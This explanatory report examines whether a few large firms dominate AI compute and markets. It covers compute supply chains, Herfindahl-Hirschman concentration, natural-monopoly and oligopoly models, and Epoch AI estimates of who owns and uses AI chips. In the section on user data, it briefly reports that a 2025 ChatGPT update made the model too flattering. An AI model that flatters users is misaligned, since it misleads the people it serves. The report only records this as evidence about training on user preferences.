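# Do large actors dominate AI compute and the AI market, and would that stabilise or centralise AI development?

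## What is the argument that large actors will dominate AI?

Building and running artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini takes very large numbers of specialised chips. The data centres that house these chips can cost billions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Economists and AI researchers have therefore argued that AI development will become concentrated in a few organisations, because those that are already large can buy the most computing power, and computing power produces the best models. Some people who accept this argument expect the industry to become steadier and easier for governments to oversee, while others expect a dangerous concentration of power.

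### Compute and the chain that supplies it

Compute is the computing capacity used to develop, train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people must combine. Compute is physical, so a chip that one company is using is not available to another, whereas anyone who holds a dataset or an algorithm can copy it.

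Training builds a model. Chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model for users, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but users ask for many answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most AI compute.

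Researchers measure the size of training runs in arithmetic operations. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A common unit for the capacity of a fleet of AI chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

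Several industries are involved in producing a chatbot. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Model developers rent that capacity to train their models, then sell customers access to the models. Economists call a firm that supplies an input upstream, and the firm that buys it and sells nearer to the final user downstream.

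The same company often has several roles in this chain. Amazon and Google supply compute to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and are large investors in it. They also compete with it through their own models and sell Claude to their cloud customers. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through those two companies, and they appear to have kept about 16 cents of each dollar, as Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported from a confidential copy of the filing.

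Companies in such a position can use their control over an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals, which is called foreclosure. Anthropic told investors that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company that sells shares to the public has to list such risks, so the warning shows only that the providers could do this, not that they have.

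### The argument in five steps

1. The capability of an AI model depends on the compute that goes into it.
2. Compute is scarce, and it goes to buyers who can pay early and heavily.
3. Large actors can do this and most others cannot.
4. More compute brings better models and more sales, and the sales pay for the next round of compute.
5. After enough rounds, a few organisations control the market.

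In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested the first step on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, techniques shared across the field, the developer's own methods and features of the individual model. They estimated that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

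Compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, but only about a third across all 809 models. The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly modest score also fell about fifty-fold among the major developers. Step 1 is therefore strong for an organisation that wants the best model in the world, but considerably weaker for one that wants a useful model.

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from a model's size and the amount of its training data, which leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Developers now get better results from that compute too, as Computer Weekly noted in its account of the International AI Safety Report. This probably supports step 1 more than it weakens it, because the extra capability still requires compute, only at a later stage.

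Evidence for the second step comes from companies that buy compute. Friar (2026), the chief financial officer of OpenAI, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "compute is the scarcest resource in AI" and that securing it takes commitments made years ahead. These commitments are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Anthropic has about $450 billion of them, running over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts, and it owes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business "regardless of actual usage". The $450 billion is roughly a hundred times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, though its revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

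Step 3 depends on what "large" means. Elon Musk founded the developer xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model had reached the top three of a widely used ranking. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June. Both cases fit the claim that a developer needs access to capital on a scale few organisations can reach, but not the broader claim that only old or sprawling companies can compete. Friar made the same point about OpenAI when she said that compute requires "the balance sheet to support it" (Business Chief, *Open AI CFO*).

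Friar also described step 4 as OpenAI's own business plan. Compute powers research, research improves the models, better models attract users, and revenue from users pays for more compute. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Capacity and revenue would grow together if step 4 were right, but also if demand for ChatGPT had simply taken off and OpenAI had rented chips to keep up. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster growth, but she offers no test of this, and as finance chief she has a strong incentive to tell investors so.

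The second mechanism behind step 4 is the structure of costs. A training run is a fixed cost, which the developer pays however many customers it has. The compute for each additional answer is a marginal cost. A developer with more customers can spread its fixed costs over more of them. In the extreme case, a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more.

Step 5 does not follow automatically, because rivals can run the same cycle. The leader pulls away only if its cycle runs faster than theirs and price competition leaves it enough revenue to reinvest. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80%, which its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) presents as part of the cycle. Lower prices may well bring in more customers, but part of the gain then goes to those customers instead of into the next data centre.

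The record so far counts against step 5. Korinek and Vipra saw strong economies of scale in the technology, which might concentrate the market in future, but they had to revise their account of the current market within about a year. Their September 2023 draft described OpenAI as the clear market leader with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4. Several of these models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters.

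Newer figures support the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that the number of developers offering the best available quality at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers typically kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, because chips, cloud capacity, data and skilled staff remain concentrated in a few firms, and the same firms increasingly work at several levels of the supply chain.

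### Hyperscalers, developers and states

"Large actor" can refer to three kinds of organisation, and the argument works differently for each.

The hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres, namely Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) pays for much of the capacity that others rent. A hyperscaler that rents to several developers can earn money whichever of them has the best model. Step 5 could therefore hold for hyperscalers even if it fails among developers, with a different developer taking the lead every few months.

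Frontier developers build models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while Google DeepMind belongs to a hyperscaler. The independent companies depend on step 4 in every round, because a weak model or a bad year of sales makes the next round of compute harder to finance.

States don't depend on sales. They can subsidise compute, build their own or deny it to others, as the United States did in October 2022 when it banned the sale of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations. They can also restrict access to AI models, even those of market leaders. A software executive recalled in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that in summer 2026 Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models, and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone.

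Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI may have used more compute than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025, although it owned very little of the hardware. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but some serve cloud customers, including Anthropic, and some serve Google's other products. Counting compute by owner therefore overstates Google's strength in AI development, while counting it by user hides how much OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the companies that rent it to them. Users decide what to train, but when a contract ends, the owner decides whether to rent to them again and at what price.

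### Concentration and market power

Concentration describes how far a few parties hold a market or a resource. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers, with each share in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is highest, at 100² or 10,000, when a single seller has the whole market. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by 3,000 gives 3.3, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three or four sellers of equal size. If the two smallest companies merge, their joint share of 30% adds 900 to the index instead of 500, and the total rises to 3,400.

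US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. That threshold comes from their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which The Global Legal Post reports they kept under the second Trump administration.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index across the whole chain. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410, both below the threshold. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, scores 8,100. On these figures, contrary to the popular picture, the least concentrated part of the chain is the use of frontier models, which gets most of the public attention. The scores depend on how the market is defined. A regulator who counted only the few most capable models, or only consumer chatbots, would find fewer sellers and might well get a higher score.

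Market power is the ability to set prices or terms without losing customers to rivals, and a high HHI does not prove that a company has it. In the invented market above, the company with 40% has little power if its customers can move to a competitor in an afternoon, but a lot if moving would take them a year. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro to caution that concentration can also rise through competition, as efficient firms win customers. Showing that large actors control the AI market therefore requires evidence about switching, prices and access as well as market shares.

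### Two rival conclusions

If all five steps hold, one conclusion is that AI development would stabilise, meaning it would become more predictable, less of a race, and easier to coordinate or regulate. People who say this can mean quite different things.

The simplest argument that dominance by a few large actors would stabilise AI development is that fewer organisations would be racing, so fewer would be tempted to cut corners on safety to get ahead, though two close rivals may race as hard as ten. Agreements might also become easier, because three companies can bargain with and monitor one another more readily than thirty can, but this also makes it easier for them to fix prices. A government would have fewer firms and sites to inspect, but each firm would have more money and more reason to lobby against inspection.

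Two further meanings of "stable" concern the health of the companies. The first is that large developers could survive a bad year, which would make finance steadier. Anthropic's own account gives some reason to doubt this, because most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and slower growth could raise the risk of default. The second is only that the same companies stay in the lead, which has not happened so far with models. An investor may care mostly about these two meanings, and an official who wants to slow a dangerous race mostly about the three earlier ones. Evidence that AI is stable in one sense does not show that it is stable in the others.

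The rival conclusion is that AI development would centralise, with fewer organisations making the decisions. Some of these decisions are commercial, such as how much to charge for access to a model and who may have it. Others are about development itself, such as what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. The most serious worry extends beyond the industry. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any cognitive work that people can do, a concentrated market would probably give the firms in control unprecedented social and political power. They call this scenario speculative, and it would require far more than a high market share.

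Dominance by a few large actors could both stabilise AI development and centralise it. If three companies trained every leading model, a regulator could put inspectors in all three, but three boards would be making choices that affect everyone else. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute partly because so few firms make the chips, and they list the centralisation of power among the risks of this approach.

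## Why might the cost of building AI leave room for only a few developers?

A market can end up with only a few firms even if none shuts rivals out. If entry is so expensive that sales can cover the costs of only four firms, a fifth will lose money or never start. Economists developed this theory for industries such as railways and electricity. It gives good reason to expect few developers at the frontier of AI. The number depends on how fast costs grow compared with sales and how hard developers compete on price.

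### Fixed costs, marginal costs and economies of scope

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a general-purpose model into three parts. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, is a fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular application, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each application. Running the model for customers is a marginal cost, which is low for each answer.

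Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents per answer, ten of which cover the building cost. The average falls to 2 cents at 100 billion answers and 1.1 cents at a trillion. These economies of scale give a developer selling a trillion answers a large advantage over one selling 10 billion, but only a modest one over a rival selling 500 billion, whose average cost is 1.2 cents.

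Developers also have economies of scope, meaning one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can correct a manuscript, plan a holiday, debug a program and answer questions about health. A developer that has paid for pre-training can therefore enter another line of business for little more than the cost of fine-tuning. The advantage shrinks where the new business needs private data. In the first draft of their analysis, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek give the example of a healthcare provider, which already has the treatment records it needs to fine-tune a model, whereas OpenAI would have to acquire them.

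### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists have a formal test for natural monopoly. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, one firm can supply the market more cheaply when:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In the invented example, one developer could supply a trillion answers for $11 billion. Two developers with half the market each would spend $12 billion in total, because each would have to build its own model. The market meets the condition, but a single supplier saves only about 8%, and customers might be willing to pay that much to have a choice.

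In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argued that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Machine learning products can have them because customers' data can be used to improve the product, which gives the first product on the market a head start over competitors. The label matters because governments have usually regulated the prices and service of natural monopolies, such as railways, electricity grids and telephone networks.

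Narechania and Sitaraman later extended the argument to the whole supply chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a small group of large firms rather than a single one. Notes to an interview with Narechania, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, call this structure a "natural oligopoly". They think open-weight models would not fix this, because anyone who runs one still needs chips and cloud capacity from the same few suppliers.

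Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply most directly in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market, and that training costs are not. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion of OpenAI revenue in 2025. An entrant that won even a fraction of such sales would recover the cost of its model.

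This comparison probably understates the fixed cost. It counts one training run, but a developer also pays for researchers and trial runs, which most published estimates leave out. It also has to start work on the next model almost immediately. Goldstein and Salib concede that frontier companies lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses to research and growth. But research that a developer must repeat every year to stay in business is a fixed cost. Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon make part of its inference bill fixed too.

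Goldstein and Salib make a stronger argument about capacity. They imagine a factory that can make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and if the two competed on price, neither would recover its construction costs. But once the first factory is at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one at the same cost. AI is closer to this second case, because a developer cannot serve more users without more chips. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and they turned out not to be natural monopolies. McNish (2026) complains that the textbook definition has made natural monopoly a "unicorn" with no real examples, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which products and services to regulate as one.

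Even a market with one seller can stay competitive if others could easily enter and leave. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea, called contestability, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* explains that they asked whether a fixed cost is also a sunk cost, which a firm could not recover by selling the asset or using it for something else. A failed AI developer can sell or rent out its chips, but it cannot recover the money it spent training a model that nobody wants, and a long compute contract may be nearly as hard to escape.

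### What a new developer has to pay for

Compute is the largest cost of building AI. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew about threefold a year because chips became cheaper. By 2023, the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million. Developers were willing to spend this much partly because of scaling laws, the regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its performance. These relationships help a company predict how well a larger model will perform, which makes paying for it less risky.

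Training costs cannot keep rising at this rate indefinitely because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, no industry can grow faster than the economy forever. AI might speed up economic growth, however. They calculate that if the trend simply continued, models would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Their first draft cited a projection in which one training run would cost more than the annual output of the United States by 2036.

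Data is a more disputed barrier. Google, Meta and xAI can train on material from their own platforms, while a new developer has to collect or buy its data. Collecting it has become harder, and one survey found that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. A developer can instead generate artificial training data with another model, but that takes more compute, so a shortage of data can increase the need for chips. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), a law article, argues that the concern about data is overstated and warns that early antitrust action could harm innovation and competition.

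Skilled researchers are scarce too, and it takes years to train more of them. They prefer employers with plenty of compute because they can work on the most advanced models there, so a developer that is short of chips also has trouble hiring. Korinek and Vipra conclude that newcomers often have to pay a premium to recruit from the leaders. But researchers can also leave and take their knowledge with them, which is one of the main ways new developers enter the market. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

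### How many developers can the market support?

A simple model turns these costs into a number of firms. Suppose that customers spend a total of S a year on AI, that n identical developers share this equally, and that each must pay F a year to have a competitive model. In the standard theory of competition between a few firms, which goes back to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each developer has sales of S/n. After paying its marginal costs, it keeps a fraction 1/n of those sales. Its profit before the fixed cost is therefore:

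S/n × 1/n = S/n²

Developers enter as long as this covers F. The last one to break even does so when S/n² = F, which gives:

n = √(S/F)

If total sales (S) are $100 billion and each developer's fixed cost (F) is $5 billion, S/F is 20. Its square root is about 4.5, so the market has room for four developers. Each sells $25 billion and keeps a quarter of that, $6.25 billion, which covers its fixed cost. If a fifth entered, each would sell $20 billion and keep a fifth, $4 billion, so all five would lose money.

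The formula uses a square root because a new entrant both takes a share of the sales and pushes down everyone's prices. Customers would therefore have to spend four times as much to support twice as many firms. This also weakens Goldstein and Salib's comparison of training costs with revenue, because even if a market's sales were thirteen times the fixed cost, it would have room for only three developers under the formula.

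Korinek and Vipra argue that the rising cost of a frontier model shrinks the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while growing demand works in the other direction. Suppose that F triples every year, roughly as spending on training compute has done, but sales only double:

| Year | Sales (S), $ billion | Fixed cost (F), $ billion | √(S/F) | Developers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
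| 0 | 100 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 15 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 2 | 400 | 45 | 2.98 | 2 |
| 3 | 800 | 135 | 2.4 | 2 |

After three years, the market is eight times as large but supports half as many developers. If sales had also tripled each year, there would still be room for four developers, and if F had stayed at $5 billion, there would be room for twelve. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that it was unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year, so demand for at least one developer's products has grown roughly in line with the old trend in training costs.

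The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that developers have the same costs and sell the same product, that customers spend the same total whatever the price, and that each additional answer costs the same to produce as the last. It also assumes that each developer decides how much to supply and lets the market set the price.

The last of these assumptions matters most. If developers sell identical products and compete on price (Bertrand competition), each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the others. Even with only two developers, the price falls to marginal cost and neither recovers any of F. A potential entrant that foresees this stays out, so only one developer remains. Fierce price competition can therefore be a sign that a market has more firms than it can support.

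Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to this situation in November 2024. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model beat Google's, the runner-up, only about 55% of the time, and many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Some developers had already given up their independence. Microsoft paid $650 million to license technology from the start-up Inflection AI and hired most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for all three deals.

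Differences between products reduce price competition. Goldstein and Salib observe that some users prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that one model may write better code while another is better at mathematics. Some customers will pay for several models even if one is cheaper or better on average, so more developers can survive than if the models were interchangeable. Limited capacity also reduces price competition, because a developer whose chips are fully occupied gains nothing by cutting its price to attract more users.

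Korinek and Vipra's change of mind suggests that the cost structure alone is a poor guide to the number of firms. In their 2023 draft, written when GPT-4 was well ahead, they found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly and that competition among less capable models would be intense. They also called a single producer efficient in principle, since rivals that train similar models duplicate the expense. After rivals overtook the original GPT-4, Korinek and Vipra kept most of their cost analysis but treated concentration as a future risk.

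The two versions can be reconciled because the original GPT-4 is a fixed standard from March 2023, and the cost of reaching a fixed standard falls. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that it halves every eight months. They remark that nineteenth-century railways would have been a much less troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. At that rate, a model that cost $5 billion to train would cost about $0.6 billion two years later. A $100 billion market could then support 12 developers, though customers would probably spend far less on a model that old. The theory therefore predicts few developers at the frontier and many behind it. The 2023 draft contains a similar prediction, that the leading models would come from one producer or a small number.

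### Why growth may not bring more developers

The analysis so far assumes that developers cannot influence F, the cost of entry. This is unrealistic for frontier developers, which choose how much to spend on a better model. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, built a theory around such choices in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He called these costs endogenous, meaning that competition determines them.

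Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as sugar and flour, larger markets could support many more firms. In heavily advertised ones, such as breakfast cereals and soft drinks, even very large markets stayed concentrated. A larger market made having the leading brand more rewarding, so the main firms spent more on advertising, using up extra sales that might otherwise have supported new entrants. His theory treats research like advertising, since both are sunk spending that makes customers willing to pay more.

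A small change to the earlier model shows how this works. Let u be the quality of a product, measured so that doubling u doubles the price a customer would pay for it. Suppose that the fixed cost rises with quality according to F = F₀ × u^β, where F₀ is a constant and β describes how steeply the cost climbs. If firms choose their quality and enter until profits run out, their number is the solution of:

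2(n − 1)²/n = β

S has dropped out of the equation, so the number of firms does not depend on the size of the market. When β is 4.5, the market supports four firms, whether customers spend $100 billion or $10 trillion. In the larger market, each firm spends a hundred times as much on quality.

The number of firms depends on β. If a developer must spend ten times as much to double what customers will pay, β is about 3.3 and three developers survive. If it must spend a hundred times as much, β is about 6.6 and there is room for five. There is room for more firms when improvement costs more because a leader then gains less by outspending the others.

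This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides. Goldstein and Salib stress that each further gain in performance takes far more compute than the last, so cheaper models stay close to the best. That implies a high β. But customers may pay several times as much for a slightly better model if it can finish a job that a slightly worse one can't, so β could be low even though technical progress is expensive. β could also differ between uses. Someone who wants an email rewritten has little reason to pay for a frontier model, while a company that automates its programming might have a strong one.

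As Sutton's theory predicts, the leading AI developers have responded to a growing market by spending much more on each generation of models. But the number of developers with competitive models has also grown, which fits the theory less well. Investors may be funding more entrants than sales can support, in the hope of owning one of the survivors. If so, the market is still heading towards the small number of developers that the theory predicts, but the theory gives little indication of when it will get there.

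### Leaders that must keep investing

A leading AI model can be out of date within months, whereas a sugar refinery lasts for decades. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this rapid ageing in a mathematical model of the industry. The paper treats an AI model's capability as a kind of capital, like a machine, except that its value depends on how it compares with rival models. When a competitor releases something better, the older model loses value even though it works exactly as before.

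Customers in their model choose between developers by capability and price. With the values that Zhang and Zhang use, a model that is 10% more capable than another at the same price attracts about 27% more business. The yearly loss in a model's value has three parts:

loss = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap

The first term covers ordinary wear and maintenance, which Zhang and Zhang set at 8%. In the second, g is the speed at which the frontier advances, and δ₁ is the resulting loss for a developer that stands still. The third applies only to developers that have fallen behind, and grows with their distance from the leader. So even the leader loses value every year unless it invests. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

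In one simulation, four equal developers compete until one stops investing, and that developer's market share then falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years. The direction is plausible, but the numbers are not very reliable. Zhang and Zhang report that the simulated decline of 23% a year matches their theory, but they get the match by setting δ₁ to 1.5. Their own formula and chosen values give a δ₁ of about 2.9, which implies a yearly loss of about 37%. A decline of 23% a year would also leave the developer with more than 10% of the market after three years, rather than almost nothing.

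The behaviour of real developers is better evidence for the general idea than the simulation is. In the 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI updated it seven times, made it more than three times as fast and cut the cost of its output by 92%, according to Korinek and Vipra. OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor took first place in the rankings.

Rapid loss of value means that developers must pay F again for every generation of models, which favours those with the most money. But it also means that a leader cannot rely on past spending, so a newcomer with enough money only has to match the current generation.

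The same model helps explain why prices have not fallen all the way to the cost of running the chips. The price of an answer has three parts: that cost, a premium that rises as the developer's chips fill up, and a markup that rises with its market share. The premium is five times as high at 90% of capacity as at 50%. A chip shortage can therefore keep several developers in business that would otherwise ruin one another through price cuts, but a glut would remove that protection.

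### Could a small lead become a monopoly?

A market tips when one firm's lead reinforces itself until the firm has nearly all the customers. Korinek and Vipra describe how this happened with many digital platforms. A first mover attracted many rivals, all of them lost money for years, and most then failed or sold their businesses. The survivors raised their profits to monopoly levels, and the prospect of those profits had drawn so many firms into the market.

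Four forces could leave room for only a few AI developers. Economies of scale and scope are as strong in AI as they were for platforms. Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network is useless without other people. Habit discourages users from switching in both cases, and a flat monthly subscription gives them a further reason not to try a second chatbot. AI may also have a feedback loop of its own, in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one faster.

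The remaining force is feedback from user data, for which the evidence is most contested. A developer with a popular model collects more conversations, uses them to improve the model, and so attracts more users. Whether this produces a monopoly depends on how much each additional conversation improves the model. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such feedback can favour firms that are behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

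Zhang and Zhang express the same question as a ratio between how efficiently a developer turns usage into useful training data and how quickly that data goes out of date. In their simulations, when the ratio is below about 1.5, an early lead fades until four developers have equal shares, which gives an HHI of 2,500. Above 1.5, a developer that starts with 10% more data than the others ends up with the whole market. The simulations clearly show how a market could tip to one developer, but not whether the AI market will, because Zhang and Zhang chose their standard value of 1.2 to fall below the threshold and did not measure the ratio for any real developer.

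They expect the ratio to rise as developers rely more on human feedback and on artificial data. Artificial data is a weak reason to expect this, since a developer can generate it without users. Goldstein and Salib think user data has already lost most of its importance. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on good problems and realistic practice environments, which a developer can build or buy before it has any customers. Training on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

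Goldstein and Salib allow for an exception. Some work, such as an electrician's, may be too hard to simulate, and a model might have to learn it by watching through a camera and directing a person on the job. A developer with many such users could then learn things its rivals could not. But it might equally have to pay people to take part, which would give the advantage to whoever had the most money.

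## Who owns the world's AI chips, and who uses them?

At the end of 2025, the five largest owners of AI chips held 71% of the world's AI compute. The five frontier developers with access to the most compute used less than half of the world's total. Only Google and Meta are in both groups. Whether compute is already concentrated therefore depends on whether we count owners or users, and on how much of the world's compute we include in the total.

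### Who owns the chips

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google is the largest owner. It had computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, which Google designs for itself, supplied almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents, while the other four companies relied mostly on Nvidia chips.

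The sixth-largest owner is probably CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a cloud company that specialises in AI chips). Epoch AI estimates its stock at about 850,000 H100e. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, had around 550,000. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any of the biggest American hyperscalers. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold most of the rest.

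No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI infers ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's sales among customers. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch relies on financial analysts for that, and their estimates for 2024 imply about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

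The researchers then compare these shares with each company's capital expenditure. Keeping Meta's share at 11% in 2025 would have implied that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips just as it was investing more heavily in AI, so they raised the share to about 13%. They also assume that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less per chip than other customers, so hyperscalers get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than they would at the average price. Epoch assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use to the company that designed them.

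Each of these inputs could be wrong, so Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values, then reports the median and a range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. The range does not account for differences in memory and software between chips that count for the same number of H100e. It can also include chips that are not yet in use, because Epoch counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

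In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Removing the duplicates raises the hyperscalers' share from about 68% to 71%. The double counting may explain why Epoch AI's newsletter gave the share as about two-thirds. The share has risen by only eight percentage points since early 2024, so the size of the increase is much less certain than the five companies' ownership of most of the world's AI compute.

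Epoch calculated these shares before finalising its figures for the first quarter of 2026, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the three months to January, the five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Earlier in 2025, the large cloud companies had accounted for about half without Meta, so the share from Nvidia's other customers had grown. Anthropic also ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own instead of rent. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch expected Anthropic to receive only 10 to 20% of the year's production, which would leave most of the rest with Google.

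### Who uses the chips

Epoch's estimates of use cover five frontier developers. They include chips for research, training and inference, whether the developer rents them or gets them from its parent company. The figures are for the end of December 2025:

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
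| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

All five had a great deal of compute by the standard of GPT-4's training. Epoch AI points out that a developer with 1 million H100e could run dozens of training runs of that size at the same time.

The OpenAI figure is among the better supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts it disclosed, assuming that it rented the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a very similar figure, 1.64 million H100e.

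The Anthropic figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. This figure fits less well with a second check, cloud spending. Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but according to the memo, it had roughly three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch AI is still almost certain that OpenAI had considerably more compute.

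For Google DeepMind, the researchers begin with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimate that 69% of it was running, or 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. They guess that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which comes to 46% of the total:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million

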